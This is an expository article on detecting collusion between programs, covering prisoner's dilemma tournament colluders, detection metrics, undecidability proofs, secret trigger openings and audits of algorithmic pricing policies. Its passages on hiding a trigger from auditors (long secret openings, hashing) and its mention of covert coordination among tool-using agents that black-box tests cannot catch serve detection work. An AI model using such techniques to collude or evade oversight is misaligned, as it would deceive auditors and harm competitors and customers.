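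Li's *Evolutionary Game Theory and Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes 100,000 small competitions, each with 10 strategies drawn at random from a set of 32. A strategy that played tit-for-tat for six rounds and then identified its opponent, as APavlov does, did better overall than tit-for-tat. OmegaTitForTat also did well against a very different set of strategies, coming 15th out of 176 in a tournament that Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran 50,000 times in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

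These results suggest that neither program needed helpers to finish near the top in 2005. They can't show that a program had no helpers, because strong programs can have them too. The Godfather plays OmegaTitForTat against outsiders, so it would probably also do well in a random field.

### Scoring the help itself

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, measured how each player's actions affected the others, rather than looking at final scores. They worked with poker, in which colluders can help each other by raising the bets to drive out a third player. Their method requires an estimate of how much each player can expect to win from any point in the game. After each action, it records how much the estimate for each player has changed and attributes the change to the player who acted.

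In one of their examples, player A's actions cost A 3 points, gain B 8 and cost C 5. Player B's actions gain A 13, cost B 6 and cost C 7. The researchers use these numbers to calculate two scores for the pair. The total impact adds up what A and B did for themselves and each other:

−3 + 8 + 13 − 6 = 12.

The marginal impact compares how each treated its partner with how it treated the third player:

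(8 − (−5)) + (13 − (−7)) = 33.

The researchers had no suitable records of human games with known colluders, so they created 14 programs and had every possible group of three play a million hands. Two pairs of programs, one strong and one weak, colluded whenever both partners were in the same game. Each partner valued the other's winnings at 90 per cent of its own. Four other programs were "accidental colluders", which always played as if the neighbour on a particular side were their partner. They were meant to resemble poor players whose mistakes happen to help another player.

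The table gives the results for one of the two ways of estimating expected winnings. Scores are per hand, in thousandths of the big blind (a compulsory opening bet), and have a margin of error of about 15.

| Pair | Designed to collude? | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong colluders** | Yes | 100.6 | 109.2 |
| **Weak colluders** | Yes | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| **Strong and weak programs that help the right-hand neighbour** | No | 37.5 | 119.6 |
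| **Strong programs that help the left-hand and right-hand neighbours** | No | 34.9 | 22.0 |
| **Highest-scoring other pair** | No | 9.2 | 5.4 |

The method easily picked out both pairs of real colluders. This is impressive for the weak pair, who lost money overall and so would not have stood out by their winnings. But a pair of accidental colluders had the highest marginal impact of any pair, and two accidental pairs had about the same total impact as the weak colluders. Mazrooei and colleagues accept that human experts might have to separate accidental from deliberate cases, and they present their scores as a way to decide whom to investigate first.

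The same idea needs some changes before it can detect one-sided defection. Both scores add together the help given in each direction, but the Godfather gives the Hitman none, so it would be better to measure only the help that the suspected helper gives. A program that cooperates with a defector, instead of defecting, raises the defector's score for that round from 1 to 5 and lowers its own from 1 to 0. Always-cooperate does this for every defector it meets, while the Hitman does it mainly for the Godfather, so comparing how each program treats different opponents would separate them.

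That comparison would not clear ALT and TCO3 of suspicion. If they followed NEG's rule, each would give OmegaTitForTat more than twice as many points as it gave tit-for-tat, and an organiser could easily take that for favouritism.

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, use the mutual information between players' actions, which measures how much knowing one player's moves helps predict another's. They report that it is a good indicator of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors and in poker. It would be less useful for a match in which one program always defects and the other always cooperates. Neither program's moves vary, so knowing one's moves doesn't help predict the other's, and the mutual information is zero.

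## Does reading the source code settle the question?

An organiser who has the code of both programs can find out what each would do in situations that never came up in their match. However, Slany and Kienreich proved that no checker can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are colluding, even under their narrow definition, Simplified Collusion. Their argument is sound, but it relies on programs that may run forever, which no tournament allows.

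### The undecidability proof

The proof builds on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The procedure would be wrong about that program, so it could not be correct for every program.

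Slany and Kienreich show that a collusion checker would solve the halting problem. Take any program M. From it they build two new programs. The first runs M and writes no moves while M is running. If M stops, the first program writes i Cs followed by j Ds. The second program ignores M and simply writes i + j Cs. With i and j both set to 1, a pair meets the definition if the first program's second move is D and the second program's is C. There are two possibilities:

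| | First program writes | Second program writes | Simplified Collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M stops** | C D | C C | Yes |
| **M runs forever** | Nothing | C C | No |

The pair meets the definition exactly when M stops. A checker that classified every pair correctly would therefore reveal whether M stops, and M could be any program at all. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker cannot exist. (As printed, the proof has the first program write its moves on the wrong tape of Turing's imaginary machine, but that is easy to correct.)

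For example, M might search the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is that no such number exists. To classify this pair, the checker would have to settle the conjecture, which has nothing to do with the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the proof establishes

The argument does not depend on the moves being suspicious. If the first program wrote C C instead of C D, the same steps would prove that no checker can always tell whether two programs both cooperate in their first two rounds.

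Henry Rice proved a much more general result in 1953, now called Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Such properties include playing tit-for-tat, ever defecting and adding two numbers correctly. People can still prove things about particular programs. For example, anyone can see that the one-line tit-for-tat function in Axelrod's second tournament plays tit-for-tat.

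Anyone can check whether two programs meet the definition of Simplified Collusion by running them until each has written i + j moves. The test never finishes only if a program keeps computing without ever writing its next move. Slany and Kienreich therefore exaggerate, at least for Simplified Collusion, when they call detecting collusion "among the most difficult questions that theoretically can arise".

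A tournament with a fixed number of rounds and a time limit on each move removes that possibility. The organiser runs the pair, reads the transcript and disqualifies any program that exceeds the limit. The 223 entries of 2004 formed 24,753 pairs, and the organisers had to run every pair to hold the tournament anyway. If the programs randomise, the organiser can record the random numbers and repeat the match exactly.

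An organiser could even deal with matches of unlimited length by requiring each program to be a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and whose current state determines its move. If one program has 10 states and the other 20, there are only 200 combinations. Within 200 rounds the pair must return to an earlier combination, and from then on the match repeats forever.

### A trigger that is hard to find

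Running a pair shows only how those two programs treat each other. The organiser may also want to know whether a program would give way to an opponent that has not entered yet, and that is not easy to find out, even with time limits.

Suppose a program defects for the first n rounds and records its opponent's moves, treating C as "true" and D as "false". It then checks whether these values satisfy a logical formula stored in its code. If they do, it cooperates for the rest of the match, however often the opponent defects. If they don't, it keeps defecting. For n = 3, the formula might be

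(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃),

where x₁ is true if the opponent cooperated in round 1, and similarly for the other rounds. Only two of the eight possible openings, C D C and D C D, satisfy all three conditions.

Checking an opening takes almost no time, even if the formula has a hundred variables, but finding one that works is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that always solves it quickly, and such a method would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ openings. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

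However, NP-completeness describes the hardest formulas, and existing software solves many formulas with thousands of variables. A designer who wanted to hide a trigger would need a formula whose solution she knew but such software could not find. A more practical option would be a cryptographic hash function, which turns a sequence of moves into a number from which nobody can feasibly recover the sequence. Her program would store only the number for the secret opening. A reader would not learn the opening but would probably ask why a prisoner's dilemma program needed a hash function.

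Her favoured program would also have to play the secret opening. If both programs were among a tournament's 200 entries, the organiser would discover the trigger by running all 19,900 matches between entries. The trigger stays hidden only if the organiser doesn't have the partner program. A competition authority may well be in that position if it can inspect one shop's pricing software but not its rival's.

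### What a reader can find

The groups of 2004 and 2005 did not hide their triggers this well. A Southampton program had to store its team's code words and compare them with its opponent's opening moves, so someone reading the source could have found the code words. The Hitman's published code is even plainer, with a variable that records whether the opponent has so far played like a Godfather and a comment that the Godfather can exploit the Hitman.

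Removing the comments and giving the variables neutral names would not have done much to hide the collusion. A reader would still see that the Hitman keeps cooperating as long as its opponent defects, and that it defects for the rest of the match if the opponent cooperates at the wrong moment. This is the reverse of what a program should do to score well. The code also calculates the time until the next handshake by adding 7, 11 or both to a starting value of 9, depending on two of the opponent's moves, which has no obvious innocent purpose.

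The code might also have exposed Constantin Ionescu, the invented student, because an organiser who compared his programs with the CosaNostra files would probably have noticed the resemblance.

But a stored sequence is not always a password. In the library's version of APavlov, the routine that classifies opponents by their first six moves looks much like a search for a code word. To tell the difference, a reader has to look at what the program does next. APavlov tries to choose a good reply to the kind of opponent it has identified, while the Hitman gives up points whenever it recognises a Godfather.

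Even that comparison can't distinguish a helper from a bad program. The code of ALT and TCO3, the suspected helpers of 2005, would have shown whether they were looking for a signal or just following NEG's rule. If they were just following the rule, the organiser would still have had to ask the entrants why they chose it.

### Strategies that nobody wrote

When a program learns its strategy, the source code may contain no line that states it. The code for the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues has no instruction to retaliate against price cuts. The programs responded to price cuts using tables of estimated profits that they had learned.

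An investigator can still get the program's complete strategy from such a table, including its off-path behaviour, by picking the price with the highest estimate in each situation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best reply to the program from a strategy obtained this way.

Neural networks are much harder to read this way. The sellers simulated in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* each use two networks, one to estimate the long-run profit from a price and one to choose the price. Changing a single parameter of the first network can alter its estimates for every situation, so an inspector is unlikely to find one number that controls the response to a price cut.

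Every run used the same learning code. In 36 per cent of the cases tested, the programs learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. When they kept prices high without such punishments, a price cut would typically have raised profits by only hundredths of a per cent. By Harrington's definition, then, the same source code produced collusion in some runs and not in others.

An investigator can still examine a learned strategy by working out which opponent would earn the most against it and comparing what the two would earn, as Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) do in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. If the opponent earns far more, it is exploiting the strategy. If both earn high profits, cooperating is the opponent's most profitable option. In the prisoner's dilemma, always-cooperate does badly on this measure and tit-for-tat does well.

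Luo and colleagues applied the measure to strategies that had learned to charge high prices together. Some of the Q-learning strategies resisted exploitation by their best opponents. Strategies from UCB, a family of algorithms that favour options that have done well or have seldom been tried, were often exploitable. Investigators can therefore use the measure to identify a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile, even if they can't find a particular line of code that does so, but they can't use it to show that anyone agreed to adopt that strategy.

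### High prices without retaliation

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a court order to remove retaliation from firms' pricing software might not bring prices down. In the paper's model, one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best single price would have earned. The other seller then draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution and ignores what its rival does.

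A small example shows how this can keep prices high. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each day one customer buys from the cheaper shop. Prices are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and competing shops would end up at 1 or 2. Instead, the second shop tosses a coin every morning and posts either 5 or 10. If the first shop always posts 4, it sells every day and earns 4 a day. If it always posts 9, it sells only when its rival posts 10, but earns 4.50 a day on average. No other price does better, so a no-regret algorithm setting the first shop's price will come to charge 9 nearly all the time. The second shop then sells whenever it posts 5 and earns 2.50 a day on average, while the customer pays an average of 7.

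Neither program contains a threat against the other. The first moves towards the price that would have earned the most, and the second does not use its rival's prices at all. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that in some such cases neither seller could gain by switching to any other program. This requires the first seller to use a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm and the second to choose a suitable distribution. Their numerical results suggest that prices in their model can reach at least 74 per cent of the monopoly level.

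The second shop's owner might have arrived at this rule without planning it, by trying several random pricing rules and keeping the one that earned the most. A test based on prices could still flag the shop, because it sells nothing on the days it posts 10 but could have earned 8 by posting 8. Hartline and colleagues' calibrated regret measures this kind of loss.

### Programs that read each other's code

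If the programs can read each other's code, they can cooperate even in a single round, where defecting would otherwise always be the better choice. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of such programs where neither owner could gain by replacing their own program.

The simplest example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies get 3 points each, and any different program gets at most 1 against it. But an extra space is enough to prevent cooperation, so if two entrants submit identical files, they have probably been in contact or copied the same source.

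Programs can also cooperate without having identical code. One kind cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs will find their proofs and cooperate, even though the rule sounds circular.

Another kind of program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating, which takes 20 steps on average. Each earlier simulation then copies the cooperative move, and so do the programs themselves. A program that always defected would average 1.2 points against this one, compared with 3 for cooperating.

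Two strangers could independently write programs that check their opponent before cooperating and that cooperate with each other the first time they meet. An organiser reading the code would see a check much like the one a colluding group's programs use, even though the entrants had arranged nothing.

### Did the designers choose their settings together?

The code of a learning program may not reveal a plan to collude, so some researchers look at the settings its designer chose. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that highly collusive prices require designers to choose their settings jointly. It regards this joint choice as explicit collusion, even though the programs never exchange a message.

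The researchers modelled the choice of settings as a game between two designers. Each designer sets three numbers in a Q-learning program: the learning rate, the share of rounds in which the program tries a random price, and the discount factor. With ten possible values for each number, each designer has 1,000 options, which makes a million combinations for the pair. For every combination, the researchers simulated 40,000 rounds of competition between the two programs and repeated the simulation 40 times. A designer's payoff was the program's average profit over all rounds, including those in which it was still learning.

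There was only one combination of settings in which neither designer could gain by changing only their own. In that combination, both programs had a learning rate of 0.12, tried random prices in about 28 per cent of rounds and used a discount factor of just 0.22. Their prices fluctuated and averaged only slightly above the competitive level.

The researchers also looked for combinations of settings that could not be changed to benefit one designer without hurting the other. In all of them, the two programs had different settings. Typically, one program learned quickly and explored a lot, while the other learned slowly, explored little and earned more. Calvano and colleagues had found steady high prices with programs that had identical settings and explored less and less over time. Carissimo and colleagues found that choosing such programs was not a best response either. They conclude that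 competing designers would be unlikely to arrive at those high prices independently. They want firms to show that they tuned their algorithms for their own profit alone.

Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In this model, two players independently choose how often their Q-learning programs explore. The programs have no memory of past moves, and the players care only about their long-run average payoff. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium both players earn more than they would in the equilibrium of a single round.

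The proof relies on programs that never explore. If one such program plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program that explores by choosing its move at random in 10 per cent of rounds, a long run of defections by the explorer eventually makes the other program defect for good. The explorer then learns to defect too, but because half of its random moves are cooperative, it still cooperates in 5 per cent of rounds. It averages 0.95 points per round and its opponent 1.2, compared with 1 each for mutual defection.

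If neither program explores, they never average less than 1 point, and some starting estimates lead them to cooperate forever. A player can therefore always expect more than 1 point by choosing a program that never explores. A combination that gives either player 1 point or less cannot be an equilibrium, because that player would switch.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Conjeaud calls any payoff above the single-round level collusive, which would include the slightly raised profits in Carissimo and colleagues' equilibrium. In Conjeaud's simulations, the players tended to explore more than was best for them jointly, because the program that explores more can take advantage of the other. This reduced collusion but did not eliminate it. The papers differ more clearly on what to do. Carissimo and colleagues would check how designers chose their settings, while Conjeaud thinks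 regulators need to address the learning technology itself, since independent choices do not prevent collusion.

The result also depends heavily on how designers judge success. When Carissimo and colleagues scored only the programs' final strategies, the equilibrium discount factor rose from 0.22 to 0.99 and the exploration rate from 28 to 44 per cent. They think this scoring makes sense only if the programs have trained together, which would itself require coordination. But a firm could train its program against a simulated competitor before using it, without contacting the real one.

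Luo and colleagues studied a setting where designers choose among pretrained strategies and decide how quickly those strategies should adapt to a new opponent. When the sellers had equal costs, each of the three types of algorithm they tested had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. For Q-learning, unequal costs and shorter interactions both reduced collusion. Independent designers could therefore end up with high prices in some markets and not in others.

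Settings can also be poor choices without being part of an agreement. Carissimo and colleagues treat settings as explicit collusion if they raise both designers' profits but are not best responses to each other. Yet finding the best responses required 40 million simulations, which would have taken a single computer about 4,630 days. Designers who kept the defaults or copied numbers from a published paper could end up with high prices without any agreement. Carissimo and colleagues consider their greatest limitation to be the lack of information about the algorithms companies actually use.

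Their argument is more convincing when one party chooses the settings for several competitors. An internet platform that supplies pricing software to its sellers may profit when they charge more, and it can adjust all the programs together without telling them. An investigator would then learn more from the platform's records of how it tested and chose the settings than from any one program's code.

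## How much harder is detection when the strategies are black boxes?

An organiser who cannot read a program's code can still test it by playing against it. But each match follows only one path through the tree of possible games, so two quite different programs may give the same replies in every match the organiser has time to play.

To measure how well two programs can pass for each other, we can limit the number of queries a tester may make. Here, a query is one trial match in which the tester chooses the moves and sees the replies. Suppose the tester receives either program A or program B, and may play q matches before guessing which it is. The tester may choose each move in the light of all the earlier replies. The programs are indistinguishable with margin ε if, for every possible tester,

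P(tester guesses B when it is B) − P(tester guesses B when it is A) ≤ ε.

If the margin is 0, nobody can do better than toss a coin. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are easy to tell apart by this standard, because a tester can do it in a single match by defecting and then cooperating.

### A secret opening

Now let A be tit-for-tat and B a copy of it with one addition. B plays tit-for-tat for the first k rounds. If the opponent's moves in those rounds exactly match a secret sequence chosen by B's designer, B cooperates for the rest of the match, however often the opponent defects. Otherwise B keeps playing tit-for-tat. B's replies during the first k rounds don't reveal how much of the sequence a tester has matched.

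If the designer chose each move by tossing a coin, all 2ᵏ possible openings are equally likely, and the tester's first match finds the right one with probability 1/2ᵏ. The second match has the same overall chance. The first must fail, which has probability (2ᵏ − 1)/2ᵏ, and the second must then pick the right opening from the 2ᵏ − 1 that remain. Multiplying the two gives 1/2ᵏ again, and the same holds for every later match. The chance of finding the opening in q matches is therefore at most

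q/2ᵏ.

Repeating openings lowers the tester's chance of finding the secret. Until the tester finds it, B replies exactly as tit-for-tat would, so choosing openings more cleverly doesn't help. A and B are therefore indistinguishable with margin q/2ᵏ.

For k = 20 there are 1,048,576 openings. A tester who plays a thousand trial matches has a less than 0.1 per cent chance of finding the right one, and needs 524,288 matches for an even chance. The protection this gives depends on how fast the tester can work. A computer that plays a thousand matches a second would try every opening in under 18 minutes. But if a competition authority could only test a live pricing program that sets one price a day, with the high and low prices as the two moves, each opening would take 20 days to try, and all of them would take more than 57,000 years.

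A designer can defeat the fast computer by making the secret longer. At k = 40, the same computer would need about 35 years. The longer secret lowers the favoured program's score only slightly. Suppose the program plays a random 20-move opening against B and then defects until round 200. On average it scores about 47 points during the opening and 900 afterwards, a total of 947. With a 40-move opening, the average total falls by 55 points to 892, and the tester's work increases by a factor of about a million.

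Someone reading the code could find the 20 stored moves without playing a match, just as a reader could have found Southampton's code words. Even if the designer stored only a hash of the opening, as in the previous section, a reader could hash all 1,048,576 possible sequences within seconds and find the one that produced it. Hashing protects a secret only if the secret is much longer than these 20 moves.

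The bound also assumes that the trigger works only at the start of a match. If B responded to the secret sequence whenever it occurred, the tester could try up to 181 different runs of 20 consecutive moves in a single 200-round match, and so search up to 181 times as fast.

### Combination locks

The argument goes back to 1956, when the American mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine from its inputs and outputs alone. He considered machines that, like combination locks, behave ordinarily until someone enters the right sequence.

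Such a lock needs very little memory. B can handle its 20-move secret with 23 states: 20 to record how much of the sequence the opponent has played correctly, two to play tit-for-tat after a mistake, and one to cooperate after a success. Tit-for-tat alone needs two. Secret openings would therefore still be hard to find if a tournament restricted entrants to small finite automata, even though that rule would make endless matches easy to analyse.

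*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed that a learner can identify any regular language exactly by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A regular language is a set of sequences that some finite automaton can recognise. In a membership query, as *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* explains, the learner presents a sequence and the teacher answers whether it belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a description of the whole language, and the teacher either accepts it or gives a sequence on which it is wrong.

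A trial match is much like a membership query, since it shows whether one particular opening unlocks the program. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* gives general techniques for proving how many queries a learner needs. For the lock, suppose a teacher hasn't chosen a secret in advance and answers "no" to every opening until only one is left. Every answer is consistent with that last opening being the secret, so a tester who only plays trial matches may need 2ᵏ − 1 of them to identify it.

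A single equivalence query would be enough to reveal the secret opening. The tester proposes that the program is tit-for-tat, and the teacher has to give a counterexample, which can only be a match that begins with that opening. But only someone who knows the program could answer, and a colluding designer has a strong incentive to falsely confirm that it is tit-for-tat. The organiser, however, may already have a counterexample in its match records.

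### Replaying the match

As with the hidden formula in the previous section, the favoured program has to play the secret opening to benefit from it. B plays exactly like tit-for-tat during the opening, so the favoured program can't recognise B in time and has to play the opening against every opponent that looks like tit-for-tat. The opening will therefore probably appear in the transcripts of many matches besides the one with B. An organiser who has seen the two suspects play each other doesn't need to guess the secret opening.

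The organiser still needs to find out which of the partner's moves matter. One way is to replay the recorded moves against B from a fresh start, changing one move each time and keeping the others the same. The table shows the first eight rounds for a four-move secret, C D D C, after which the partner always defects.

| Move changed | Tester's moves | B's replies |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | C D D C D D D D | C C D D C C C C |
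| **Round 1** | D D D C D D D D | C D D D C D D D |
| **Round 2** | C C D C D D D D | C C C D C D D D |
| **Round 3** | C D C C D D D D | C C D C C D D D |
| **Round 4** | C D D D D D D D | C C D D D D D D |
| **Round 5** | C D D C C D D D | C C D D C C C C |

The tester always defects in the last three rounds. B responds by cooperating if the first four moves are intact and defecting if any of them has changed. Changing the fifth move makes no difference, so the trigger ends at round 4. For a 200-round match, the organiser needs at most 201 replays, one for each changed move and one with no changes, however long the trigger is.

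The same method works on more complicated handshakes. In the 24-round example from the 2004 tournament, the Godfather cooperates for three rounds, defects for five and cooperates again in round 9. According to the code Slany and Kienreich published, a tester who changes the Godfather's fourth move to C will see the Hitman defect from round 5 to the end of the match. Changing the second move has a delayed effect. That move helps set the interval between handshakes, so the change postpones the next one from round 9 to round 16. The recorded cooperation in round 9 then comes too early, and the Hitman defects from round 10 onwards. An attentive tester would infer from the delay that the second move carried information.

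The code words Southampton used in 2005 would have been harder to find this way. To protect against noise, they corrected up to three errors in 15 moves, so changing any single move would not have affected recognition, and the tester might have concluded that the programs had no trigger. The tester would have had to change at least four moves at once to break the recognition.

Replays could also have helped show whether ALT and TCO3, the suspected helpers in the single-entry league, were following NEG's rule of playing the opposite of the opponent's previous move or responding to a signal. Under NEG's rule, changing one of the opponent's moves would have changed only the next reply, whereas spoiling a signal would have changed a long run of replies.

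The remaining question is whether the trigger was set off on purpose. Ordinary play may have set off the supposed trigger in ALT and TCO3, but it is very unlikely to produce a particular random sequence of 20 moves. If each of 200 entrants independently chose a random secret and a random opening, one program's opening could match another's secret in 39,800 ways, but the expected number of accidental matches would be only about 0.04.

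But even an exact match does not show that the two designers agreed on the sequence. The winner's designer might have found it in B's published code, or in the record of an earlier tournament in which B helped its intended partner. Slany and Kienreich designed the Hitman to resist this kind of takeover. B's designer would then have planned to help another program, but not the one that won. To find out which had happened, the organiser would have to ask how the winner's designer got the sequence.

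### Drawing a map of a pricing policy

A search for secret openings takes so long because a program's next move can depend on many earlier moves. Most pricing experiments use simpler programs, which base each price only on the prices from the previous period. A tester who can query such a program with every possible pair of previous prices can learn its whole strategy. With two firms and 15 possible prices, that takes 225 queries per program.

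Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, a preliminary draft from August, study what an authority could learn in this way. They assume that the programs have stopped learning and always give the same answer to the same question. The authority draws a graph with a dot for every possible pair of prices, called a state, and an arrow from each state to the pair of prices the programs would choose next. Each state has one outgoing arrow, so following the arrows eventually leads to either a state that points back to itself or a repeating cycle. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call this state or cycle the attractor.

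The paper's smallest example has two firms and three prices, which gives nine states. The low price is the competitive one, the high price is the monopoly price, and the third is halfway between them. The table describes two of the paper's graphs, one competitive and one fully collusive.

| Prices last period | Next prices, competitive graph | Next prices, collusive graph |
|---|---|---|
| **Both high** | Both low | Both high |
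| **Both low** | Both low | Both high |
| **Any of the other seven pairs** | Both low | Both low |

In the collusive graph, if one firm undercuts the high price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. This is a reward-punishment scheme with one period of punishment. Almost every path back to the high price passes through the state in which both prices are low.

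Maximum betweenness measures this bottleneck. For each state outside the attractor, we count the starting states whose paths to the attractor pass through it, including the state itself, and take the largest count. In the competitive graph, every state leads straight to the attractor, so each lies only on its own path and the maximum is 1. In the collusive graph, the punishment state lies on its own path and those of seven other states, so the maximum is 8.

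Eschenbaum and Meylahn also count the arrows that enter the attractor, including the one from the attractor to itself. They find nine in the competitive graph and two in the collusive one. The average number of steps to the attractor rises from 0.89 in the first to 1.67 in the second. An authority can calculate all three measures without knowing the firms' costs or how many customers would leave at a higher price, but it needs both the competitive and the monopoly profit to calculate the Collusion Index.

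### How well the map works

The three-price game is small enough to list every equilibrium in which the firms remember one period. There are 101 across different discount factors. The table groups them by the attractor that the most states lead to and gives the averages for each group.

| Main attractor | Equilibria | Collusion Index | Maximum betweenness | Arrows into attractor | Steps to attractor |
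|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both low** | 28 | 0 | 1.00 | 6.75 | 0.85 |
| **Both at middle price** | 48 | 0.70 | 5.33 | 4.33 | 1.38 |
| **Both high** | 25 | 1 | 7.52 | 2.48 | 1.96 |

Maximum betweenness is exactly 1 in every equilibrium in the first group and at least 5 in every equilibrium in the last. Over the whole set, its correlation with the Collusion Index is 0.94.

This test is less accurate than it looks, because it misses a permanent-punishment strategy, the pricing version of grim trigger, in 27 of the 28 equilibria in the competitive group. No other state leads back to the supracompetitive price, so that price forms an isolated part of the graph, while most of the remaining states lead to the low price. The measures use only the largest connected part, which looks just like competition, so two firms could charge the monopoly price for years and pass the test.

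The correlation depends heavily on which attractor is chosen. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn measured the graph around the attractor with the highest price instead, the correlation for maximum betweenness fell from 0.94 to almost zero. Under permanent punishment, no path leads back to the high price, so there is no bottleneck on the way.

Another of their measures can mislead. They expect collusive graphs to have fewer attractors, because a scheme with temporary punishment must be able to return to the high price from almost anywhere in the graph. But permanent punishment adds an attractor, which an authority using this measure would count as a sign of competition.

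An authority could avoid much of the problem by looking at the prices. It has to enter prices to query the strategies, so it will usually know which states have high prices, and it could examine every attractor instead of only the largest. It would easily notice a graph with two resting points, one of them at an isolated high price. But it would then have to decide whether that price was above the competitive level, which raises again the questions about costs and demand that the measures were meant to avoid.

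Eschenbaum and Meylahn next applied the measures to programs that had learned their strategies. They trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs for a million periods each, in much the same market as Calvano and colleagues used. The test requires both competitive and collusive examples, so they used six discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. Programs with low discount factors give little weight to future profits and mostly learn to compete.

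Over all 1,800 pairs, the Collusion Index had a correlation of 0.67 with maximum betweenness, −0.67 with the number of arrows entering the attractor and 0.57 with the average number of steps to it. These signs match the predictions from the small game. But the first two measures each account for only about 45 per cent of the variation in the index, and the last for about a third, so a pair's graph is a rough guide to its profits.

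The measures work best where collusion is most common. At a discount factor of 0.1, hardly any pair kept prices high, and the three correlations were close to zero. At 0.95, the correlation for maximum betweenness reached 0.73. Among pairs at that discount factor with an index above 0.8, the median maximum betweenness was 223 out of a possible 224, so a single state lay on nearly every path back to the usual prices.

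The map covers every possible deviation at once, while the forced-deviation test cuts one price and records the rival's response. But a low-price state that every disturbance leads through may not be a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that trained programs cut their prices even after a rival had raised its own, and this behavior would produce the same pattern in the map. To show that the low prices deter undercutting, the authority would still have to calculate whether a firm could profit from a longer deviation.

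The blind spot matters less for these programs than for the small game. Calvano and colleagues' programs never learned grim trigger, a strategy of permanent punishment. In 97.7 per cent of the new runs, the programs' actual play ended at the attractor of the largest part of the graph. A designer who knew about the test could still write a permanent-punishment strategy by hand.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn also made 500 new pairs by matching programs that had trained with different partners. Their average index was only 0.14, compared with 0.65 for the original pairs at the same discount factor. Their maximum betweenness still averaged 89 out of 224, and among these pairs alone it had almost no relation to the index. An authority that treated every large bottleneck as a sign of collusion would accuse some firms whose prices were close to competitive. The number of arrows into the attractor was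 more closely related to the index, with a correlation of −0.46.

The pattern also appeared in 600 runs of a different learning algorithm with five prices, where the correlation for maximum betweenness was 0.66. All these tests used simulated markets with two firms, and the researchers offer no cutoff for other markets. They propose using the measures to choose which policies to examine more closely. A bottleneck might reflect a practical constraint on the firm's prices, or an arbitrary response to a situation the program rarely met in training.

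### Random, changing and very large policies

If a program chooses its prices partly at random, each state can lead to several others. The authority then has to replace the single arrows with a table of probabilities, and one query per state is no longer enough. If the program picks between two prices, the authority needs nearly 400 queries per state to estimate the probability of each price to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Covering all 225 states would take more than 86,000 queries to each program. The measures described above do not apply directly to this table, because they assume that each state has only one successor.

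A program that keeps learning is harder to audit because its pricing policy can change. The authority can freeze a copy and record how it responds to test prices, but the program may be using a different policy a month later. If the authority tests the live program instead, the program may learn from the test prices. Repeating the audit at intervals would help, though the policy could still change between audits. The authority would also have to check that the copy it received matched the program setting prices in the market.

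The size of the map grows very quickly with memory. If n firms each choose from m prices and their programs remember l periods, the number of states is

m^(nl).

With 15 prices and two firms, two periods of memory give 50,625 states and three give 11,390,625. An authority could test the programs on a sample of these states, but Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that the sample might miss the responses that reveal a bottleneck. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that some hidden coordination is too sparse for any black-box test to detect better than chance.

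Eschenbaum and Meylahn think learning programs are unlikely to use such large state spaces, because the programs would have trouble learning them too. A program would probably condense the history into a few useful quantities, such as a rival's average price, which the authority could then map. This is reasonable for programs that learn, but a designer who wants to hide a trigger can also condense the history. There are 2⁴⁰ possible sequences of two players' moves over 20 rounds, about a trillion, but tit-for-tat with a secret 20-move opening needs only 23 internal states.

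How much the authority can find therefore depends on whether it is allowed to set a policy's states directly. Eschenbaum and Meylahn assume it would know which variables a policy uses and how one state leads to the next. With that access, a tester could try both of the opponent's moves in each state of the 23-state program with 46 queries. The results would show a chain of 20 states ending in one that always cooperates. A tester who could only start new matches would still face 1,048,576 possible openings.

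## What can statistical tests on prices and bids detect?

A competition authority that can neither read nor query a firm's pricing program may still have the firm's prices, and in an auction it usually has all the bids. Economists have developed statistical tests, called screens, that flag suspicious prices or bids for further investigation.

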